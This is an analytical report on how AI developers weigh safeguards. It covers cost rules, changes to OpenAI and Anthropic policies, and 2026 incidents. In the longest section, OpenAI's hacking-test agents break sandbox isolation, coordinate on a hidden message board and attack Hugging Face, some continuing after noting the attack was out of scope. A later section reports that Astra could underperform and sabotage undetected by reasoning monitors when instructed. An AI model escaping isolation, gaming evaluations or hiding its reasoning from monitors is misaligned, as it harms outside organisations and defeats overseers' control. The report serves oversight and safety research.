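Safety frameworks give some idea of U, but their thresholds differ widely. OpenAI's 2025 framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 2026 rulebook starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

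Suppose all of Alder's extra safeguards, including the delay they cause, cost $100 million. The cut-off is 0.05% if they would prevent $200 billion of further damage, and 10% if they would prevent $1 billion.

Combining deaths and dollars also requires a price per death. The 2026 rulebook pairs 50 deaths with $1 billion, which implies $20 million per death. The older framework pairs "thousands" of deaths with "hundreds of billions" of dollars. If those mean 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, it implies $100 million per death. OpenAI probably didn't intend either figure as a price, but anyone who applies the cost rule to both kinds of harm has to choose a price.

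Nobody has a reliable figure for p. No attack with an AI model has yet done harm on the scale of OpenAI's 2025 definition, so there is no past frequency to use. p also depends on whether Alder is capable enough, whether somebody tries, and whether the attempt gets past the other protections, all of which are uncertain. If each of these has a probability between 10% and 50%, the chance of all three is between 0.1% and 12.5%.

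Years of work on safety frameworks haven't settled the question. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, summarises Anthropic's review of its policy. The review found that the policy had not created a consensus about how risky various models were, and that the risk was particularly unclear in biology. Developers can also be confidently wrong. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist said the company wasn't running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

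The probability also depends partly on what the developer does. Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change that chance through how they build and test their models. If criminals hear that Alder's maker monitors accounts, fewer may attempt an attack. The company might then see few attacks, conclude that p is low, and remove the monitor that was keeping it low.

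OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It gave no probability, but its standard makes sense if the cut-off is something like 0.05%, because a few days of tests could hardly show that the probability was below that.

### What the cost rule leaves out

The rule often works without an exact value for p. If the cut-off is 2% and all the reviewers' estimates are between 5% and 40%, they don't need to agree on a figure. But if the plausible range is 0.1% to 12.5%, honest reviewers can put p above or below the cut-off, and whoever chooses p in effect makes the decision. A manager who wants to release Alder can lower an estimate from 3% to 1% without making any claim that a colleague could disprove.

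If U includes human extinction, almost any probability is above the cut-off, so the rule recommends nearly every safeguard that has some chance of helping, including never releasing Alder. Some people would accept that conclusion. A more common response is that nobody can estimate very small probabilities well enough to base such a large decision on them.

The rule also applies to only one release at a time. Suppose a company leaves out a safeguard at every release because p is 1.9%, slightly below the cut-off. Over 20 releases, it has a 32% chance of needing the missing safeguard at least once, and at one release every seven weeks, this takes less than three years. The company can offset moderate financial losses with the savings from its other releases, but not if the first loss bankrupts it or kills thousands of people.

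The people who pay for a safeguard often aren't the people it protects. Suppose Alder's maker is worth $20 billion, an attack would do $200 billion of damage, and safeguards cost $100 million. The company can't lose more than it's worth, so its cut-off is about 0.5%, while the cut-off for society is 0.05%. If p is 0.2%, the company saves money on average by leaving the safeguards out, even though the expected damage to everyone is $400 million, four times what the safeguards cost. Making developers liable for the damage would help, but only up to the amount they could pay.

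Some of the losses from safeguards fall on people who gain little from them, such as a computer security student whose questions Alder refuses to answer. The rule adds up everyone's losses, but the total doesn't show whether it's fair for the student to bear this loss.

### Fixed limits and choices that work in many scenarios

A fixed risk limit is the highest risk that a company may impose on others, however expensive the safeguards are. British safety regulators, for example, generally treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. If such a limit applied to Alder, its maker couldn't justify exceeding it by saying that the monitor was too expensive. Once the risk was below the limit, the company could use the cost rule to decide whether to reduce it further.

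AI developers haven't adopted anything so precise. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it doesn't define how much risk may remain. The closest it comes to a fixed limit is requiring the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. This limit on capability is easier to apply than a limit on probability, because testers can measure whether Alder finds zero-days but not the yearly chance that somebody causes a catastrophe with them.

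A fixed limit on probability still requires an estimate of p. A small change in that estimate can greatly change what the company has to pay, which gives the company a reason to conclude that its model is just below the limit. Anthropic used this argument against its own old thresholds.

Another method is to choose an option that has acceptable results in many scenarios, without giving each scenario a probability. The table shows invented costs, in millions of dollars, for three choices that Alder's maker might consider.

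| Choice | Alder is harmless | A gang misuses an account | Alder attacks an outside computer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No extra safeguards | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Strong account monitor | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Simpler monitor and isolated computers | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

One way to use the table is to compare each choice with the best choice for the same scenario. With no extra safeguards, the company could lose $4.5 billion more than necessary if the gang attacks. With the strong monitor, it could lose $4 billion more than necessary if Alder itself attacks. With the combination, it could lose at most $500 million more than necessary. The combination therefore looks best, although it's the cheapest choice only if Alder attacks an outside computer.

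The cost rule sometimes gives a different answer. If the company knew that the chance of an attack was 2% for the gang and 1% for Alder, having no extra safeguards would be cheapest on average, at $150 million against $224 million for the combination. If the chances were 6% and 4%, the combination would be cheapest. A company that can't tell which situation it is in, and chooses the combination to protect itself against the more dangerous one, would pay an average of $74 million more than it needed to if it were in the safer one.

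The result depends heavily on which scenarios the company includes. The table leaves out the employee who copies the model, for example, and a far-fetched scenario would count as much as a likely one. It would make sense for Alder's reviewers to start with the cost rule and use a table like this only when the plausible values of p fall on both sides of the cut-off. They should also set a fixed limit for irreversible harms.

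### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The calculations so far assume that the gang can only use Alder. If a competitor sells a similar model without a monitor, the gang can use that instead. If 90% of attackers would switch, Alder's $10 million monitor prevents $51 million of damage instead of $510 million, and the cut-off rises from about 2% to about 20%. If 99% would switch, the monitor prevents only about $5 million of damage and isn't worth buying even if an attack is certain.

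This argument is the basis for OpenAI's clause allowing it to lower a safeguard when a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protections. Fortune reported that critics of the 2025 framework objected to this clause. The conditions for using it include staying more protective than the rival, and OpenAI promises to share information showing that it has done so.

The argument is reasonable for one company but produces a bad result if every company uses it. Suppose five developers sell similar models, a monitor costs each of them $10 million, and attackers always go to a developer without one. A single monitor would prevent nothing, so no developer has a reason to buy one alone. Five monitors would cost $50 million and prevent all $510 million of damage, which is worthwhile for society if the probability of an attack is above about 10%.

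OpenAI's conditions don't fully prevent this. Every developer with a similar clause could lower its safeguards until they were only slightly better than the least careful developer's. OpenAI also requires that an adjustment not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but each company would judge only its own adjustment, which might look harmless because of the ones others had already made.

### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

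Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version extended the exception to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

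Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic kept its existing protections but changed how it would decide on new ones. It used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors didn't match it. Now it starts from a lower level and goes higher if others do or if it has a clear lead. For example, protecting model weights from thieves working for a government became a recommendation for the whole industry.

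The company's main reason was competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

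Under the cost rule, Anthropic was adding lost safety research and lost influence to O. Those losses could be real, and could be large enough to outweigh the benefit of a pause. But nobody can measure them, and counting them leads to the conclusion that also earns Anthropic the most money, so outsiders have good reason to want more evidence for these losses than for the cost of computer chips.

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises. He still thinks it broke promises that people had relied on, and that this made later trust and coordination harder between companies and with governments. The objection is serious because of the problem of the five monitors, where each developer would pay for its own monitor only if it trusted the other four to pay for theirs. A company that wants a joint slowdown needs the same kind of trust, so it loses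 something important when its word becomes less reliable.

Williams and Freund expect that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They point out that a pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report in which the company admits to high risk and justifies the release anyway would attract much less attention. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation than it had by then.

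Williams and Freund nevertheless prefer the change to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, but the company believes it would then have fallen behind. It could instead have kept the pledge and used the exception, but this would have given it a reason to argue that each release added only a little risk, even when that wasn't true. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old policy, so they think the world lost less than the headlines suggested.

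The new policy has two provisions that make it harder to use competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk others already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The company also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. This promise moves Anthropic towards more careful developers, whereas OpenAI's clause lets a company move towards the least careful one.

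Amodei thinks this upward pressure is stronger than people realise. He tells new employees who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. If he's right, a safeguard on Alder could prevent more damage than attacks on Alder alone would cause, because rivals might copy it. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to follow its mission. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, more than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

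The delay Anthropic announced in November shows that a company can still slow down without a pledge. Amodei called it proactive and said no safety incident had caused it. OpenAI, too, held back GPT-6.1 Astra and acknowledges that its safety requirements slow its releases.

Amodei's proposals for all developers are much more demanding than what Anthropic will try alone. According to Nolan, he wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, while Anthropic itself will test a wait of 14 days. This fits his view of competition, since a company loses ground every day it waits unless its rivals wait too. The old pledge was more demanding still, because it had no time limit. A pause until Anthropic could protect its model weights from a well-funded government might have lasted years.

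## When have the chosen measures not fitted the threat?

Several of the pauses in 2026 followed incidents in which a developer had prepared for a different danger from the one it met. OpenAI had put its strongest safeguards on the models it sells, largely to stop customers from misusing them. In July, most of the harm came from a model that OpenAI was testing and never meant to release. Nobody had told the model to attack a real organisation.

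### How a hacking test reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data (a "flag") as proof. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs at release. For the test, it had switched off the safeguards that stop customers from hacking with its models, because a model that refuses a task looks less capable than it is.

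OpenAI relied instead on isolating its *agents*, copies of a model that work on tasks with software tools. It gave each agent a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes these controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time.

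The isolation depended on three false assumptions: that the package service had no serious unknown flaws, that agents with separate tasks would stay separate, and that an agent with an impossible task would fail harmlessly.

OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them mainly on its staff's use of frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement-learning runs. It considered these the riskiest workloads because they can combine capable models with tools and access to sensitive systems. The monitors didn't cover every run with tools, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they weren't running on these evaluations.

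On 8 July, agents began leaving messages for one another in the package service. Over the next few days they used previously unknown flaws to reach the internet and then Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

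Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board, and some that found it refused to take part. But those that joined shared discoveries and divided up the work. METR found that they reached some milestones that no agent could have reached alone, so a developer that tests one agent at a time may underestimate what a group can do.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and saw a limited amount of internal data. The attack was serious for Hugging Face, but it was far below what OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm.

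Part of the explanation is in the test itself. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than a solved one:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

In this case, an impossible task gave hundreds of capable agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. Test designers would normally regard such a task as a minor fault, because it lowers every model's score by the same amount.

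OpenAI's report emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR's report thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked. Many agents already had their flags but believed OpenAI would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

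### The warnings OpenAI had

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or didn't act on several warning signs before the breach. The technical report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage still didn't know what the board meant |
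| 27 June | An alert showed suspicious activity inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
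| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual activity involving the package service's access rights | OpenAI stopped the tests, found the connection and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face detected and announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection about eight weeks after the internal team's observation.

OpenAI's repairs in early July were competent. It removed shared credentials, blocked the weak points it knew about and unintentionally erased the agents' message board. But it then restarted the same kind of test, which still included impossible tasks. The agents had as much reason as before to look for a way out, and they set up a new board in only a day.

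Better monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI believes that its late-August monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But when OpenAI went back over the records, it specifically improved its monitors at spotting behaviour it already knew was there, so the monitors available in early July might have done worse.

An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. In June the responders received one, correctly traced it to the evaluation, and let the run continue. Another monitor might only have produced another alert that they didn't act on. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also building a tool that can halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

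Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, criticised the gap in monitoring. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), he calls closely monitoring agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". In its defence, OpenAI says it had prioritised the highest-risk workloads, which is a reasonable policy when monitoring takes a lot of computing power.

OpenAI's mistake was in how it prioritized where to monitor its agents' reasoning. A sealed-off hacking test looks fairly safe as long as the seal holds, so OpenAI had in effect relied on the isolation when deciding where to monitor. When the isolation failed, nothing was monitoring the agents' reasoning. The models in this test also had fewer restrictions than any customer's, which was a reason to watch them more closely.

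OpenAI already had protections that would have fitted the threat better. In preliminary experiments after the incident, ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software made models more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure during ExploitGym. The company couldn't have left every protection on, because it wanted to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model. But a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning and raises an alarm wouldn't have lowered their scores.

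OpenAI now requires monitoring for every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. High-risk workloads have two separate layers of network isolation, and OpenAI has removed the package service from the environment where the incident began. It is also training models to report a broken task and stop, which addresses why the agents cheated as well as how.

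### Tests that weren't properly sealed

Nine days after OpenAI went public, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured hacking evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. The evaluations dated back to April, so some of the errors had probably gone unreported for about three months. Mythos 5 had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

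Like OpenAI, Anthropic had chosen a test environment, but it assumed that the environment was set up correctly. The two failures need different remedies. OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary that the company had tested, so the company needed a second boundary behind the first. A misconfigured boundary may never have worked, and a developer can often discover that in minutes. For example, before Alder's maker lets the model into its mock hospital network, an engineer could try to reach an outside address from inside the network. The engineer should repeat the check before each run, since several small, seemingly unrelated changes can open a gap that wasn't there the week before.

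Misconfiguration also makes a model's behaviour harder to interpret. If a developer tells a model to attack the computers on a mock network and one of them is real, the model may have no way of knowing. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence of misbehaviour, because some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task and carried on anyway.

In early August, Meta disclosed a similar incident. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a model that Meta was developing hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test. A developer that hires outside testers therefore depends on how well they isolate the model, as well as on its own isolation measures. On 7 August, OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to its testing partners for riskier evaluations.

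Anthropic paused some training that summer and moved engineers into security work. The disclosures don't make clear how much of this would have prevented the original mistake, which a routine check might have caught.

In all of these incidents, the evaluation was itself the dangerous activity, whereas safety frameworks mostly treat an evaluation as a way to learn about a danger. OpenAI's April 2025 framework came close to anticipating this, warning that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. But for a model rated High for hacking, OpenAI required safeguards against the model's own misconduct only before *large-scale internal deployment*, meaning wide use by its staff. A hacking test doesn't obviously count as that.

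### Astra reaches a level with no written safeguards

OpenAI had no test for the problem that mattered in the GPT-4o update. The tests for GPT-6 Astra worked, but the framework didn't specify which safeguards the result required.

The 2025 framework left the Critical-level safeguards to a later update, and OpenAI was to halt development until it had specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written by an outside reader that spring, noted that the response to Critical abilities was important and that OpenAI hadn't yet worked it out.

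Leaving the top level blank probably seemed reasonable at the time, because no OpenAI model had reached High for hacking. Progress was much faster by the end of the year. GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could be High. The forecast was good, and the company treated a model as High two months later. But it did not prepare OpenAI for the level above High, which arrived within nine months.

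On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet new, stricter security controls, and began monitoring all of the model's tool use, including in training and evaluation.

Eleven days later OpenAI still hadn't changed the framework. The company was "in the process of rewriting" it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

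OpenAI published no update to its Preparedness Framework before the release. The post of 1 September still linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the April 2025 version, which the rulebook of May 2026 hadn't replaced. OpenAI may have had a finished standard for Critical models internally, but if so, outsiders couldn't read it before the release.

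It isn't clear that OpenAI broke its own rule. The framework required it to specify safeguards but didn't say they had to appear in a new version of the document. The August posts describe isolation, monitoring and protection of the model's weights in some detail, so a sympathetic reader could count them as the specification. OpenAI expected to update the document, which is weaker than promising to. A stricter reader would object that the company kept developing Astra for more than three weeks while it was still working out what a Critical model needed.

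The larger problem is that OpenAI told the public what it required of a Critical model at almost the same time as it said Astra met those requirements. If a company sets the standard before it sees the model, outsiders can check whether the safeguards meet it. Astra's safeguards may well be good, but outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had written the standard to fit them.

Some of the evidence for the safeguards is encouraging. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and built a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The test is relevant because it resembles the July incident, but that also means OpenAI had trained and tested Astra with that kind of failure in mind, and the next failure may be different.

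Monitoring models' reasoning, an important safeguard that OpenAI greatly expanded after July, may fit Astra less well than it fitted earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) later reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

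These were adversarial tests, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning. But the tests make another favourable result harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Astra probably behaves better, since it also did better on tests of its actions. But if it's less likely to write down incriminating reasoning, some of the difference could be misbehaviour that the monitors no longer catch.

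### Was any of the protection unnecessary?

When Astra launched, OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", including for people doing defensive security work. They may also interrupt long-running agent tasks and tasks that don't appear to involve security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the paused action and continue, but if a business uses Astra through its own software, the task stops.

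OpenAI plans to relax these safeguards as it learns more, which seems the right approach for a model at a new level of danger. It didn't publish an estimate of how many legitimate tasks they would block, so we can't tell whether they would slightly inconvenience defenders or seriously hinder them.

OpenAI's emergency pause in July also affected safety and alignment research, which nobody wanted to stop. The company later gave that research priority for its new, more secure environment. A developer choosing a safeguard can easily overlook that it may delay the development of others.

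Biology offers a better test of whether safeguards were unnecessary, because researchers can measure how much a model helps. In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI adopted stronger biology safeguards as a precaution, without having shown that their models needed them. That summer, a team ran a randomised trial with models of about the same generation.

In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet, and had them attempt laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it.

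With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. A standard approximation gives the 95% range for this ratio:

0.79 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76)) ≈ 0.22 to 2.8

The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it. If the models had really doubled the rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the researchers would have needed around 320 people in each group, four times as many.

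The rest of the results point slightly the other way. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate was also wide, from 0.74 to 2.6, so it includes the possibility of no benefit.

The trial is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists. The result makes it more likely that the precautionary safeguards adopted that summer prevented little harm from novices, at least at first. But it can't show that adopting them was a mistake, because the companies had to decide before the results existed, when even a small chance of a very large harm could justify them.

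The trial also can't show which safeguards later models need. It was published about half a year after the experiment, and by then OpenAI had replaced its leading model at least twice. Newer models may give better advice about failed experiments, and people may have become better at asking for it. As of October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a similar trial with that year's models. A developer that removed its biology safeguards because of the 2025 result would be applying a measurement of an old model to a new one.

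### Why the record shows one kind of mistake

All but one of the cases above involve too little protection or a rule that came too late. Mistakes of too little and too much protection aren't equally likely to become public, so these cases aren't good evidence that developers nearly always protect too little.

Suppose that over several years, developers leave out 10 safeguards they needed and build 40 they didn't. Half of the missing safeguards lead to a public incident, but someone documents only one of the 40 unnecessary ones. The record will then contain five cases of under-protection and one of over-protection, although over-protection was four times as common. These figures are invented, and the true ratio could as easily be the reverse, but either way the record would show mostly under-protection.

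Under-protection leaves evidence that people outside the developer can find. Hugging Face had a break-in to investigate, and it could announce the break-in without OpenAI's permission, which it did. An unnecessary refusal, by contrast, usually affects only one customer. The developer may notice if enough customers complain, and it has a commercial reason to fix the worst cases, but it rarely has a reason to publish them.

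The record is also missing many cases of under-protection. In May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI run used Hugging Face accounts without authorisation. OpenAI described this publicly only in August, after the larger July attack had prompted a thorough search of its records. If that attack had failed, the public might never have heard about the May incident. Anthropic's disclosure came within days of OpenAI's but concerned tests going back to April, and Meta's followed about a week later. Companies seem to find more incidents once they have a reason to look, so a company with poor monitoring can have a cleaner record than one that searches carefully.

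The public record is incomplete even for a well-known incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official scope as starting on 26 June, but nearly all of the records it read were from 7 July or later. It didn't investigate the earlier incidents in training, how OpenAI had handled its warnings, or the planned fixes. The public has only OpenAI's account of the decisions that matter most to this case, such as letting the June run continue.

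METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The records were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these pressures makes the report more credible, but the same pressures would exist in any voluntary investigation.

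METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The public would learn much more about under-protection, but not about over-protection, which produces no incident to investigate, so the public record could become more skewed towards under-protection.

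Developers could collect some of the missing evidence. Suppose Alder's account monitor stops 500 tasks a day and the company has people review a random sample of 50. If 45 are legitimate, the monitor is probably stopping about 450 legitimate tasks a day. Before deciding whether to enforce a proposed rule, the company could also try it in observation-only mode, in which the monitor records the tasks it would have stopped but allows them to continue.

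If a company published these figures for each release, outsiders would have a measure of over-protection to compare with the list of incidents. The figures would cover only the burden on honest customers, so they wouldn't show whether the hospital gang would have attacked without a monitor.

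## How can a choice be changed after it has been made?

If Alder's account monitor stops 450 legitimate tasks a day, the company can loosen it in an afternoon. Missing the hospital gang is harder to correct, because the gang may have its attack code before anyone notices. The company's options then depend mostly on what it arranged before release, such as how many people have the model and whether somebody on duty is allowed to switch it off.

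### Starting with a small group

A company that is unsure about its safeguards can release a model to a few customers first. Suppose 300 vetted customers each give Alder 20 tasks a day, which makes 42,000 tasks a week. If Alder does something dangerous in 1 task out of 10,000, and the monitor always recognises it, the company has a 98.5% chance of seeing it at least once that week (1 − e^(−4.2) ≈ 0.985). If Alder does it in 1 task out of a million, the chance is only 4%. After a general release with 10 million tasks a day, the rarer fault would appear about ten times a day.

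A small release therefore exposes fairly common faults but often misses rare ones. It also reveals little about the gang, because vetted customers don't behave like criminals. The company has to decide beforehand what result would stop the wider release, because otherwise the trial will only delay it briefly.

For the riskiest abilities, a company can keep access limited to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI does this with Daybreak, for people who defend computer systems, and Rosalind, for life scientists, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Anthropic described a similar plan in October 2024. It would vet partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work, and count the vetting as making up for any safeguard it relaxed for them.

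Such programmes become more important as the default safeguards get stricter. OpenAI tightened its limits on high-risk security requests when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits hinder some legitimate research into software flaws and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. A hospital's security team could avoid much of these problems with verified access. But the gang could pose as a security consultancy or steal a real consultant's login, so the company should keep monitoring verified accounts and be able to cut them off.

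### Noticing a problem and stopping the model

After release, OpenAI blocks some requests as they arrive and investigates others later. In the later investigations, AI agents and human reviewers look for customers who are hacking, working on biological weapons or using the model's answers to copy it, and for misconduct by the model itself. They can combine evidence from several accounts. If a gang asks about hospital software from one account and about encrypting records from another, a filter that reads one request at a time may let both through.

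A company can only review records it has kept. Anthropic set a goal of determining how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards, and it had finished an internal report on this by April 2026.

Finding a problem achieves little if it takes hours to stop the model. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work.

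In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research workloads. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains how it works. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer, and Control Room denies permission if somebody has stopped the task. Because the software stores permissions briefly, the model can take up to 35 seconds to stop after the order. If Control Room itself fails, OpenAI's frontier research models stop too, so a model can't avoid being stopped by disabling Control Room.

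The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitor gives the order. If the responders in September spent most of their two and a half hours deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved them very little time. OpenAI's other change probably matters more. When a monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet, the work now stops automatically and people investigate afterwards.

That rule suits research, where a false alarm interrupts one experiment. If Alder's maker used it for customers, a false alarm could cut off every hospital that relies on Alder. A better rule would let the monitor suspend a single account automatically and require a person on call, day and night, who can suspend the whole model.

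### What lets a model advance at OpenAI

An OpenAI post from 18 November 2026 divides a model's life into research, use by staff and use by customers. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage the model is entering | What it can reach | Evidence and protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without internet access | Repeated attempts to break the isolation, monitoring of all the model's output |
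| Internal use | The internet, staff messages, source code, company infrastructure | Tests of alignment and monitorability, replays of past programming work, misuse classifiers |
| External use | Customers and their own tools | More safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards, alerts from internal use, outside testing of the most capable models |

*Alignment* here means that a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI doesn't think it can rely on alignment alone during research, so it runs the model's code in a sandbox, inside a virtual machine, on a network with no connection to the internet. It then has groups of its strongest models try to escape.

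Moving the model to internal use removes much of this isolation, and OpenAI calls the move a major change in risk. Beforehand, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around restrictions and how easily a monitor can follow what the model is doing. It also takes records of real programming tasks and checks what the new model would have done at the same point. OpenAI normally expects staff who use the model for programming to run a further check, which reviews risky actions and can send them back to the user.

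Internal use then provides evidence for the release decision that no mock hospital can, because staff give the model real work. But OpenAI points out that its researchers' tasks differ from customers' tasks, that monitors miss some misconduct, and that blocking a bad action hides what the model would have done next. Alder might behave well for six weeks with software engineers and still do something dangerous in its first week at a hospital.

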